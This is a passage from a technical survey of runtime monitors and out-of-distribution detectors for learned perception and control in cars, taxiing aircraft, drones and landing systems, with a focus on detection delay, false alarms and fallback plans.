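| 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 71% | 2.5 ms |
| 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 89% | 17.7 ms |

The ensembles are clearly the best here, and five small networks run faster than SelfOracle's autoencoder. But the comparison has two weaknesses. Grewal and colleagues gave each detector the threshold that worked best on these same failures, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. The detectors also raise false alarms at different rates. ThirdEye predicts more failures than SelfOracle at 3 s, but three in four of its alarms are wrong.

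The warning time needed depends on the fallback. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), full braking at 8 m/s² needs a lead time of v/2a, or 0.84 s. An alarm in the window 2 s before the failure is early enough for that, and by this standard, replacing SelfOracle with an ensemble of 50 raises the share of avoidable failures from 79% to 99%. Grewal and colleagues take 3 s as sufficient at this speed, and with that lead time the ensemble misses one failure in six. None of these figures covers the 4 s that Stocco and Calzana had reserved.

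The averages also combine very different results for extreme and milder weather. In extreme weather, the 50 networks caught every failure 3 s ahead. In the milder weather, they caught 70%, and an ensemble of ten caught 79%. A mild shift can evidently still send a car off the road, and it gives less warning.

SelfOracle did worst with the faulty networks, where its share fell from 82% at 1 s to 41% at 3 s. The images were ordinary until the car began to leave its lane, and the autoencoder probably reacted to that departure.

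Autoencoders have also lost ground as detectors of unfamiliar images. In a 2026 comparison of nine common detectors, scores based on distance or density in a network's internal features did better than autoencoders' reconstruction errors. The tests used simulated and real driving images, including weather changes and deliberately manipulated images. They measured accuracy and computing time, but not how long before a crash each detector would raise an alarm.

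### Predicting the failure instead of the shift

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal. In their example, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Changing the pole's mass made the motion very unlike the training data, but on average the controller still kept the pole up.

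Their monitor predicts the vehicle's path over the next five steps and computes the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle, minus a required safety distance. It raises the alarm if the result is less than C, an allowance for prediction error. C is chosen so that a fraction δₜ of recent errors exceeds it, and the monitor adjusts this fraction as it goes:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. With their settings, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. In the long run, one prediction in ten therefore misses, whatever happens to the inputs.

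This guarantee needs no assumption about the data, an advantage over ordinary conformal tests. But it holds only for a long-run average, and δₜ takes time to adjust. Even if every prediction misses, δₜ needs 22 steps to fall from 0.1 to zero, and the monitor can measure each error only after the five predicted steps have passed. Large new errors also enter the set from which the monitor calculates C, which speeds up the response somewhat.

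Lin and colleagues report timeliness, the number of steps by which an alarm precedes a violation of the safety distance. Timeliness can't exceed five steps, the length of the forecast. At ten steps a second, that would be half a second, too short to stop from 30 mph even with full braking. A longer forecast would give more warning but would be less accurate. The monitor also assumes that the positions of the vehicle and the obstacles are known exactly, which they wouldn't be if the car's camera were fogged.

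### Controllers trained by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding good results. Each action changes what the controller observes next, so a fault may show up only in how the vehicle responds. For example, a weak engine can make the vehicle move less than it should while each sensor reading, taken alone, looks plausible.

In 2021 Danesh and Fern framed the task as detecting a change in a system's dynamics. Their baselines used the prediction errors of recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier inputs. In 2023 Haider and colleagues introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). It uses several networks, each of which predicts a range of possible next states from the current state and action, and draws sample predictions from all of them. Its score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the nearest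 sample, so a surprising state scores low if any network produced a sample close to it.

DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues published in 2024, needs no model of the dynamics. For each sensor reading, it computes a large set of statistics over a recent window. It then applies an isolation forest, which scores a point as more unusual the fewer random splits it takes to separate it from the rest. A sequential version, DEXTER+C, accumulates these scores with a CUSUM.

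*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) compared PEDM with seven other detectors on a lunar-lander game. The lander's state consists of eight numbers, such as its position, speed and tilt, and the controller chooses among four engine commands. Each episode lasts up to 500 steps, and a fault begins at step 166, which leaves up to 334 steps to detect it. The benchmark has nine kinds of fault, with 20 episodes of each.

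PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but took 271.9 steps on average to raise an alarm, longer than any other detector. It was slow because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score PEDM gave to any held-out normal step, whereas most other detectors used a high percentile of normal scores. A single outlier in the normal data can make a maximum-score threshold almost unreachable.

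The table compares the best-ranking detector with the fastest one for the five harder faults. AUROC is in brackets, and 0.5 is chance.

| Fault | Best-ranking detector | Fastest detector |
|---|---|---|
| Engine command sticks | density estimate, 45.3 steps (0.919) | Mahalanobis distance, 32.1 steps (0.889) |
| All movements exaggerated | PEDM, 297.3 steps (0.927) | window statistics, 26.9 steps (0.899) |
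| Exaggeration grows gradually | PEDM, 326.1 steps (0.869) | window statistics, 81.3 steps (0.799) |
| Observations arrive late | PEDM, 322.8 steps (0.697) | window statistics, 72.6 steps (0.533) |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | PEDM, 334.0 steps (0.636) | CUSUM, 145.9 steps (0.470) |

For late observations, the detector based on window statistics seems to be more than four times as fast as PEDM, although its ranking is hardly better than chance. False alarms alone could produce this result. An alarm that sounded at random in 1.3% of steps, with no input from the lander, would also have an average delay of about 73 steps. A threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores would produce false alarms at nearly that rate, in about 1% of normal steps.

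CUSUM's result in the last row is even more suspicious. An AUROC of 0.470 means its scores tended to be slightly lower with the fault than without it, so its alarms are very unlikely to have been responses to the fault. Raising alarms at random in 0.6% of steps would give the same average delay.

Other fast alarms appear to be real detections. When all movements were exaggerated, window statistics separated faulty from normal steps almost as well as PEDM and raised the alarm 270 steps earlier. But Mittag and colleagues don't tabulate how often each detector raises a false alarm on normal runs at its working threshold, so it is hard to tell whether a fast alarm is a real detection or a false alarm.

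The averages are also difficult to interpret because Mittag and colleagues count an episode without an alarm as a delay of 334 steps. PEDM's average of 334.0 in the last row therefore means that it never raised a useful alarm. Its average of 322.8 for late observations could come from 19 missed episodes and one alarm after 110 steps, or from 20 alarms just before the end of the episode.

### The same detectors with similar false-alarm rates

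*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026) tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander, several walking robots and a simple video game, with ten separately trained controllers for each task. It set nearly all detection thresholds at the 95th percentile of normal scores.

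Their own detector, ACTI, uses two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the current state from the next one. ACTI takes the difference between the log-likelihoods that the two networks assign to what happened, and measures how far this difference is from its normal value at that point in an episode. The score is this deviation averaged over the last 20 steps.

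| Detector | Normal steps with an alarm | Average delay in steps | AUROC | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 5.0% | 11.1 | 0.958 | 1.7 µs |
| PEDM | 4.9% | 12.5 | 0.917 | 222 µs |
| Window statistics | 4.9% | 38.9 | 0.898 | 14 µs |
| DEXTER | 4.9% | 46.4 | 0.905 | 18 ms |
| DEXTER+C | 4.2% | 131.8 | 0.900 | 18 ms |
| CUSUM | 5.1% | 182.5 | 0.740 | 2.6 µs |

In the November results, PEDM, the slowest detector in July, is among the fastest, and its delay does not differ significantly from ACTI's. Much of the improvement must come from the lower threshold. Some may come from the choice of faults, because the comparison uses only the four kinds that Mittag and colleagues could control reliably in all six tasks. Those four exclude late observations, so the results don't show whether any detector catches that fault quickly.

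Without its backward network, ACTI ranked steps about as well as the full version and raised the alarm 2.2 steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this forward-only version. For faults of medium severity, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

These short delays depend on allowing very frequent false alarms. If normal steps raised alarms independently at a rate of 5%, a false alarm would come every 20 steps on average, or once a second at 20 frames a second. Even a detector that raised alarms at random at this rate would have an average delay of only 19 steps. For the best possible test, the formula ln(γ)/D suggests that reducing false alarms from one in 20 frames to one in ten hours would make the delay roughly 4.5 times as long.

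The comparison is less even than the second column suggests, because real false alarms come in bursts. DEXTER+C is probably an extreme case. Its threshold is set from the highest value in each normal episode, so only about one normal episode in 20 should contain a false alarm. An unsmoothed detector that sounds in 5% of steps would give at least one false alarm in practically every 500-step episode. DEXTER+C therefore has a long delay but gives false alarms in far fewer episodes, a difference that is lost when detectors are matched by their share of steps with an alarm.

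Some of these detectors would be too slow for use in a car. DEXTER took between 4 and 117 ms per step, depending on the task. The slowest task had 128 input numbers, far fewer than a camera image has, and even at that size DEXTER would fall behind a camera that delivers a frame every 50 ms.

### Why a ranking score can't time an alarm

AUROC compares every shifted frame with every normal one, regardless of the order in which they arrive. Suppose a shift lasts 100 frames. Detector A gives the first 40 shifted frames ordinary scores and the last 60 scores above those of any normal frame. Detector B gives the first 60 the high scores and the last 40 ordinary ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.8, but B can raise the alarm at the first shifted frame, while A can do so only at the 41st. The monitor in the braking example had 38 frames, so the car would stop in time with B but crash with A.

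AUROC also does not account for the alarm threshold. Suppose 999 in 1,000 normal frames score below 1, the other scores 10, and every shifted frame scores 2. The AUROC is 0.999. A threshold just above 1 would catch the shift immediately, but a threshold of 10, the highest normal score, would never catch it.

This happened in the SelfOracle experiments too. Stocco and Calzana tried five image-reconstruction networks, each with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

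| Reconstruction network | AUROC | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77% | 4.6% |
| Recurrent network that predicts the next image | 0.915 | 10% | 0% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 56% | 4.5% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72% | 5.2% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 4% | 2.2% |

The first two networks rank the windows almost equally well, but one predicts nearly eight times as many failures as the other. The recurrent network never raised a false alarm, which suggests its fitted threshold was too high. A lower threshold might have made it as useful as the variational autoencoder.

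AUROC can even be high when a detector detects nothing. Scores often rise towards the end of a normal episode, for example as the lander touches the ground, so comparing steps after the onset of a fault with steps before it counts this drift as detection. In July, a detector based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge had an AUROC of 0.901 by that method, but it fell to 0.539 when Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal episode that had the same random seed.

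### What a study has to report

Whether an alarm comes in time must be judged on individual runs at a fixed threshold. The four studies with the most complete results only partly answer this question.

| Study | False alarms | Delay or warning time | Missed failures or faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and Calzana | share of windows | at least 50 frames before failure | counted separately |
| Grewal and colleagues | only through precision | 1, 2 and 3 s before failure | counted separately |
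| Mittag and colleagues, July | not tabulated at working thresholds | average delay after onset | included as 334 steps |
| Mittag and colleagues, November | share of steps | average delay after onset | included as the rest of the episode |

Detectors should have the same mean time to false alarm before their detection delays are compared. Matching the share of frames that raise an alarm is not enough, because alarms come in bursts. Matching precision is not enough either, because precision depends on how much normal driving the test includes. Showing with 95% confidence that false alarms average no more than one every ten hours requires 30 hours of normal driving without a false alarm. The normal runs in the SelfOracle study total about three hours.

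Normal runs can also show whether a fast alarm is a response to the fault. The time from step 166 of a normal episode to the first false alarm is the delay the detector would have without any fault. If that delay is about as short as the delay with a fault, the detector is not responding to the fault. Mittag and colleagues already generate a normal twin for every faulty episode, so this check would take little extra work. It would also catch a detector that was already sounding before the onset, which their definition gives a delay of zero.

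An average hides the slow runs, so a study should also report the spread of delays and the share of runs in which the alarm comes within the time budget. Runs without an alarm should count as failures, because assigning them an arbitrary delay makes the average depend on how long the researchers let the episodes run.

Measuring lead time requires running a test until something fails, and the two reinforcement-learning benchmarks don't record failures. The driving studies do, but they measure warning time on recordings in which nobody reacted to the alarm. Running each scenario twice from the same random seed, once with the fallback and once without, would show how many crashes the alarm prevents and how many it causes by triggering needless braking.

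## 2020 to 2026: aircraft monitors and controllers that keep a safe stop available

Aviation already limits detection delay for one kind of sensor, satellite navigation. This limit, called the time-to-alert, is the longest time allowed between a navigation error growing too large and the warning not to rely on the signal. ICAO sets it in *Annex 10 — Volume I* (2018), the international standard for radio navigation aids, which countries write into their own rules.

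One such national rule, *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6* (2019), gives limits for each GPS satellite. The probability that its ranging error exceeds a set bound without a warning reaching the receiver within 10 s must be at most 1 in 100,000 per hour. The probability that its signal drops out unexpectedly must be at most 2 in 10,000 per hour. The second limit discourages needless warnings, because these also take the signal out of use. The Philippine authority CAAP (2023) notes that further requirements apply when satellite navigation guides landings in the lowest visibility.

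Under this rule, a warning after 11 s counts as no warning. The delay is measured from when the error becomes too large, which may be some time after its cause appeared.

These figures would be hard for a camera monitor to meet. With one false alarm in 5,000 hours at 20 frames a second, ln(γ) is 19.7, and CUSUM would detect a shift of one standard deviation in about 39 frames, or 2 s, if the frames were independent. If they carry only two independent observations per second, the delay grows to about 17 s.

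The guidance for learned components is much vaguer. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) quote a European objective that users should learn of unsafe conditions early enough to act "in a timely manner". They add that the ASTM standard for run-time monitors lets the designer decide when to switch to a backup.

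### The taxiing demonstration of 2020

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a system that Collins Aerospace built in a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers by that estimate. Engineers can't trace a trained network's behaviour to written requirements the way they can for other flight software, so Collins surrounded the network with conventional monitors.

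The preferred monitor calculates the distance from the centreline by adding up the velocities that GPS measures. A conventional image-processing program detects the painted line, and the system uses its result when GPS is missing or less accurate. If both fail, an inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence.

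The system also has an out-of-distribution detector, which helps decide when the aircraft can resume normal taxiing after an intervention. A delay in this detector is less dangerous than in a car that relies on such a detector for the alarm, because the other monitors track the aircraft's position.

The system can tell the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops. For example, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s and pointing 7° away from the centreline drifts 0.6 m sideways every second. At half the speed it drifts 0.3 m, so a monitor receives twice as many frames per metre of drift.

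For the demonstration, Collins deliberately trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another learned from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. Cofer does not report detection delays or the number of needless stops.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are simpler than the network. For taxiing they can, because GPS and inertial sensors measure position without the camera. Those sensors would not help with a network that looks for people on the runway.

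*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) combines run-time monitoring of a similar system with a statistical analysis of the network. Torens and colleagues describe a related system whose monitor checks factors such as the time of day, blur and dirt against fixed limits, and can switch to another network or a conventional controller.

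### A plan that doesn't need the camera

Halting is usually safe on a taxiway, but a delivery drone whose vision system fails above a busy road can't safely land there. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller that avoids positions with no safe way out.

It uses model predictive control, so at every time step it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then replans. It makes two plans each time. The normal plan relies on the position that a neural network estimates from the camera. The fallback plan uses only measurements that stay reliable when the network fails, such as speed, and must end in a recovery set.

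A recovery set is a set of states in which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely without the camera. Let x be the vehicle's state, g(x) the reliable measurements, π the rule that turns them into a command, and w a disturbance such as wind. If f gives the next state, a set R of safe states is a recovery set when

f(x, π(g(x)), w) is in R for every x in R and every possible w.

An aircraft stopped on the runway with its brakes on is in a recovery set, and so is a drone that has landed beside the road.

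The fallback plan must reach the recovery set despite any expected disturbance and any perception error up to a chosen tolerance. The controller works out every state the vehicle could pass through under the plan and accepts it only if all of them are safe. The fallback plan and the normal plan begin with the same step. If the alarm sounds one step later, the vehicle can therefore continue the fallback plan instead of making a new one from an estimate that may be wrong.

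In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of road where it was not allowed to land. The controller slowed the drone while it could still land on the near side, and sent it across only after finding a plan that ended on the far side. A second controller looked for a fallback only after the camera had failed, and its drone came down on the road.

### How early the alarm has to sound

The vehicle is safe if every perception error before the alarm stays within the tolerance. The alarm therefore has to sound at or before the first step with a larger error. If it sounds one step later, the newest fallback plan starts from a wrong position and the guarantee no longer holds.

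The fallback time drops out of the time budget, because the controller always leaves enough room for the fallback. The alarm comes in time if

detection delay + computing time ≤ time from onset to the first large error.

When the weather worsens slowly, several seconds can pass before the shifted images cause a large error. When mud hits the lens, the first shifted image may already cause one, so the monitor has to react to that image. A monitor that needs seven frames would then be in time only if all seven arrive before the controller next uses the camera.

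### A threshold learned from failures

A conformal p-value normally compares a new frame with normal examples. Sinha and colleagues compare it with examples of failure. They record runs in which they know the vehicle's true position, and find the first step of each run at which the perception error exceeds the tolerance. The anomaly scores at these steps form the calibration set, A. If no scores are tied, the monitor computes

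q = (number of scores in A above the new score + 1) / (|A| + 1)

for each new frame, where |A| is the number of recorded failures. It raises the alarm if q is at most 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of a missed failure.

Suppose A contains 19 failures and δ is 10%. The alarm sounds when the new score exceeds the scores of at least two of those failures. If a new failure occurs under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible ranks among them. The monitor misses the failure only if its score has one of the lowest two ranks, so the chance of a miss is 2 in 20, or 10%.

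This method uses only one frame from each run to avoid correlated frames, because separate runs are independent. An earlier alarm also counts as in time, so checking every frame can't increase the chance of a miss.

The method limits misses even when the anomaly score is poor, but it does not limit false alarms, which a poor score causes. If the scores were purely random, a monitor with δ = 10% would raise the alarm on about 90% of normal frames, and the aircraft would hardly move. With ordinary conformal p-values, a poor score delays the alarm instead, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

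### What the guarantee requires

Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe throughout a run with a probability of at least

1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of failures in calibration and in real use. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

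TV is zero if the conditions stay the same and the engineers collect the failures with the same controller, using a monitor with access to the true error. Otherwise it is hard to bound. Failures collected in rain, for example, give no guarantee for flights in glare. The method suits a change that engineers expect, such as moving an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe, where they can make trial runs first. It offers much less protection against conditions that nobody thought of, and those conditions are a large part of the reason for having an out-of-distribution detector.

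A useful monitor also needs more recorded failures as the accepted risk falls: at least 20 for a risk of 5%, 100 for 1%, and 100,000 for 1 in 100,000.

The guarantee is conservative when failures are rare, because the proof assumes every run contains a large error. If only one taxi run in 1,000 contains one, a 5% chance of missing it means that a large error goes undetected in one run in 20,000. But collecting 20 failures would also take about 20,000 real runs. A simulator could produce them much faster, although any difference between its images and real ones would add to TV.

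### The X-Plane test

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The aircraft taxied at about 5 m/s and had to stay within 6 m of the centreline. They trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings and used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the anomaly score. The tolerated errors were 1.3 m in position and 7° in heading. The controller made one decision per second, and its fallback was to brake to a stop.

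Every run began in clear conditions. In about a third of them, darkness, blur, image noise, rain or snow began to degrade the camera images after 13 to 19 s and reached full strength 5 s later. Sinha and colleagues used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing.

The share of missed failures stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero for risks down to 5%. No aircraft left the runway when the risk was set at 10%. Over 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

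These are good results for a monitor calibrated on so few runs, but 5% is close to the lowest risk that this calibration could support. About 33 of the 100 runs probably had bad conditions, and 33 failures are too few to certify a risk below about 3%. The false-alarm figure is also limited by the number of test runs. About 600 of them had no shift, and even with no false alarms in those runs, the true rate could still be one needless stop in 200 runs.

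The gradual onset also helped the monitor. The controller made about five decisions before the bad conditions reached full strength, whereas a sudden failure would have allowed fewer. Sinha and colleagues counted the alarms that came in time but don't report how many seconds each had to spare.

### Making room for a slow detector

A larger tolerance gives the monitor more time. If the position error grows by 0.5 m per second, it passes 1.3 m after 2.6 s and 2.6 m after 5.2 s. But with a larger tolerance, the controller has to allow for more error in every plan, so it drives more cautiously even in good weather.

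A simplified calculation shows how much room the tolerance takes up. An aircraft that brakes from 5 m/s at 1 m/s² rolls 12.5 m before stopping. If its heading is 7° off, it moves 1.5 m sideways in that distance. If its position estimate may also be off by 1.3 m, the estimated position has to stay within 3.2 m of the centreline to be sure of stopping inside the 6 m limit. If both tolerances double, it has to stay within 0.4 m, which would make normal taxiing almost impossible.

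Another approach would be to keep the tolerance and plan for an alarm that comes after the first large error. The controller would then have to allow for the worst steering that errors could cause before the alarm. The table gives the largest safe distance from the centreline, assuming that the steering can turn the aircraft by up to 5° per second and that the aircraft brakes in a straight line after the alarm.

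| Time from first large error to alarm | At 5 m/s | At 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.2 m | 4.3 m |
| 1 s | 1.3 m | 3.6 m |
| 2 s | no safe position | 2.7 m |

At 5 m/s, a delay of 2 s leaves no position from which the aircraft is sure to stop on the runway. At half the speed, the same delay is acceptable, because the aircraft covers less ground before the alarm and needs a quarter of the braking distance. Slowing down at the first sign of trouble, as in the Collins system, could therefore make a slow detector usable. But that sign must come before the large error, so the aircraft would need both an early warning, which may often be false, and a slower, more reliable alarm.

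### Monitors trained on failures

The size of a perception error doesn't reliably predict whether it will cause an accident. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) therefore trained a monitor to recognise images that would lead a taxiing aircraft off the runway.

Gupta and colleagues first used the flight simulator X-Plane to find every starting state from which the aircraft would leave the runway within 8 s. At each of about a million grid points, covering the aircraft's position and heading, the simulator drew the camera image and the vision network turned it into a steering command. They then used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to work backwards from the runway's edge and find the states that lead there. They repeated this for three runways, in the morning and at night, under clear and overcast skies. They took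 20,000 images from each of the 12 combinations, labelled each image by whether its state led off the runway, and trained a classifier on all 240,000.

They tested the classifier in the late afternoon at the same airports and at two new ones. It recognised 90% to 97% of the dangerous images. It flagged images in which the vision network mistook runway markings for the centreline. It also flagged one view by day but correctly accepted it at night, when the runway lights helped the vision network find the aircraft's position.

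Labels based only on the size of the perception error did worse. They marked as dangerous some states from which the aircraft recovered, and missed others where a small error grew into a failure. An ensemble of five vision networks also did poorly, because its members sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Ensembles gave the best warnings in Grewal and colleagues' simulated-driving tests, but the driving result may not carry over to aircraft.

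The criticism of error-based labels applies less to Sinha and colleagues' controller. It plans for every error within the tolerance, so a small error shouldn't cause a failure. It can still stop needlessly after a large but harmless error, which probably explains some of the stopped runs that would have ended safely.

Gupta and colleagues' fallback slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image and returns to normal control as soon as an image isn't flagged. A single false alarm therefore has almost no effect, so the monitor can act on each image without waiting for a window of images to fill.

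But the braking is gentle, at 0.25 m/s² for 25 images per second. Stopping from 5 m/s takes 500 flagged images, or 20 s, and the aircraft rolls 50 m. The training labels mark aircraft that would leave the runway within 8 s, or 40 m at that speed. In one test condition, the fallback reduced the share of starting states that led to failure only from 25.75% to 18.24%. Braking at 1 m/s² would stop the aircraft in 12.5 m and might have prevented many more failures. The braking could also become stronger as flagged images accumulate, so that an isolated false alarm would slow the aircraft only slightly.

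The classifier is also learned, so a shift in its inputs can cause errors. It failed to recognise some dangerous images from one runway because the runway had yellow lines, which none of the training runways had. It also made mistakes near the boundary between safe and dangerous states, where almost identical images lead to different outcomes. Gupta and colleagues suggest using several successive images, which might help but would add to the detection delay.

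### Monitoring a landing

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 deal with cameras that help an aircraft land. All three score their monitors on single images, and none measures the time from a failure to the alarm.

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapted a check that satellite receivers use to find faulty measurements. Their network locates the four corners of the runway in the image, which gives eight coordinates. The aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the coordinates contain more information than needed, and an error in one corner usually makes them inconsistent.

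The monitor finds the aircraft position that best fits the corners and calculates where they should appear in the image. It divides each mismatch by the network's estimate of its uncertainty, then squares the results and adds them up. If the estimates are right, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and averages 2. In the test, Valentin and colleagues moved the far end of the runway by 184 m, and the sums were clearly separate from the normal ones.

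The known shape of the runway, like the equations of motion in the F-8's sensor tests, shows what a correct measurement should look like. A gross error can therefore show up in the first bad image. The network processes 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop, so an alarm could follow within a fraction of a second.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the network's estimates of its own uncertainty. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing these by about 20%, because the network is slightly overconfident. An engineer who skips this correction and aims for one false alarm in ten hours, at 30 independent images per second, would set the threshold at 27.8. If the true errors are 20% larger than the network estimates, that threshold produces a false alarm about every nine minutes.

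The check can also miss a fault that shifts all four corners together, such as a camera that has moved in its mounting, because a slightly different aircraft position would put the corners in almost the same places. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect a fault when the errors are perfectly correlated.

Torens and colleagues worked on detecting people on an air taxi's landing site. They flew a six-rotor drone 12 times, with mannequins on the ground in all but the first flight, and recorded 6,993 images. One monitor checked whether altitude, speed, camera angle and location were within the detector's design limits. In a labelled sample of 587 images, the detector found 51% of the mannequins overall and 87% of those in images taken within the limits.

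Another monitor measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges in each image. On the last flight, Torens and colleagues covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to blur the view. The edge measure stayed at or below 0.01 on that flight and at or above 0.1 on the others, so one image would have been enough to detect the tape.

In this design, each rejected image switches on a warning light, a counter shows how many images the monitor rejected in the last 30 s, and the pilot decides whether to abort the landing. At 15 images per second, the maximum rate, the counter covers 450 images. It helps distinguish a lasting fault from a brief one, but the difference could take many seconds to become clear. The monitors were not connected to the autopilot during the flights, so the tests don't show how soon a landing would have stopped.

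Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three monitors for a network that finds the runway in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. The first checks that the aircraft is within the intended approach path. The second uses the same four image properties as Torens and colleagues, and the third looks for unusual values inside the network. The network made an error on 20% of 2,212 test images. The table, calculated from their results, shows how often each monitor rejected the images with errors and how often it rejected the others.

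| Monitor | Rejected when the network was wrong | Rejected when the network was right |
|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues report that the three monitors together catch about half of the errors but also reject correct results on 31% of all images. More seriously, the table shows that the image-property monitor hardly distinguishes errors from correct results on this test set, and collecting more frames would help very little. The monitor of the network's internals is the most informative of the three, but a CUSUM on its decisions would still need about 200 independent frames to detect that the network had begun to fail, if it were allowed one false alarm every ten hours at 20 frames a second.

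The image-property monitor is much better at detecting a strong shift. It rejected every image with moderate defocus blur, compared with 19% of the original images. A CUSUM on its decisions would raise an alarm after about nine such blurred frames, or less than half a second. But it rejected only 20% of images with slight frosted-glass blur, although that blur raised the network's error rate from 20% to 27%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

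### Stopping and going around

An aircraft stopped on a taxiway needs no further guidance to stay there. In flight, the usual fallback is a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the landing and climbs away. It can't slow down much to gain time, because its wings need speed to produce lift.

Sinha and colleagues simulated a simple case in which a drone lost its vision while landing. The recovery set was all heights of at least 2 m, from which the drone could keep climbing without knowing its position. Their controller aborted the landing and flew away, while a controller without a fallback plan crashed. The drone had a perfect monitor, so the experiment shows that the plan works but not that a real monitor would raise the alarm early enough.

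An airliner flying a typical 3° approach at 70 m/s descends 3.7 m during each second of detection delay. If it takes 3 s to respond to the alarm and then reduces its rate of descent by 1 m/s every second, it loses about 18 m more before it starts to climb. To avoid touching the ground, it must therefore be at least 20 m up when the failure begins if the detection delay is 0.5 s, and at least 54 m up if the delay is the 10 s allowed for a GPS satellite warning.

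Below that height, the aircraft needs either a faster alarm or a way to finish the landing without the camera. Valentin and colleagues point out that small errors in the image have a larger effect on the calculated position at low altitude, so monitoring may also become harder there.

The consequences of false alarms also differ. A needless go-around uses fuel, and the aircraft still has to land, perhaps with the same faulty camera. A needless stop does little harm on a quiet taxiway, but on a runway it can block other aircraft. The Collins system was meant to minimize needless stops. An air taxi that can hover has more options. Torens and colleagues suggest that it could wait in a safe position and check again, ask a pilot for help or land somewhere else.

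## 2024 to 2026: change detection on the errors of traffic prediction

A self-driving car constantly predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds, and it can soon check whether each prediction was right. A monitor can look for a change in the prediction errors instead of in the camera images. Guo, Su and two colleagues applied CUSUM to these errors in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, first released in September 2024. By March 2026, Guo and Su had added two more detectors, one for errors that alternate between a low and a high level, and one called DC-MMD that needs no model of the shifted errors.

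Forecasts can fail in ordinary-looking scenes, which an image monitor might not flag. In one example from the 2024 paper, debris on the road makes a car swerve slightly. The forecaster wrongly predicts a lane change, so the self-driving car brakes abruptly and the car behind may hit it.

### One number for each forecast

The monitor reduces each forecast to one number, usually the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over all steps. If a three-step forecast is off by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, the average error is 1 m. The alternatives are the error at the last step (1.5 m) and the root mean square error (1.08 m), which gives more weight to large misses.

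The tests use recordings from three datasets. NGSIM covers traffic on two American highways, nuScenes covers city driving in Boston and Singapore, and ApolloScape covers dense traffic in Beijing. Two neural networks make the forecasts. GRIP++ represents road users as a graph, and FQA uses an attention mechanism to weigh how they affect one another.

None of these recordings has a marked point where a shift begins, so the researchers created the shifts. They altered the past path that the forecaster receives, searching for the small change that most increases the forecasting error while keeping the movement physically plausible. In the 2024 paper, the average error rose 35% to 165%, depending on the dataset and the forecaster. The paper's text gives the mean increase as 148.8%, but the figures in its table average 93%.

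### How much the test has to know

CUSUM needs the density of the errors in normal driving, f, and their density after the shift, g. In these datasets, a single bell curve fits the errors poorly, and a mixture of several fits them better. A revision from April 2025 compared three versions of the test, each using less information than the one before. The table shows their results for GRIP++ on ApolloScape, which has two frames a second.

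| What the test uses | Average evidence per shifted error | Delay in errors | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures for both f and g | 1.98 | 3 | 1.5 s |
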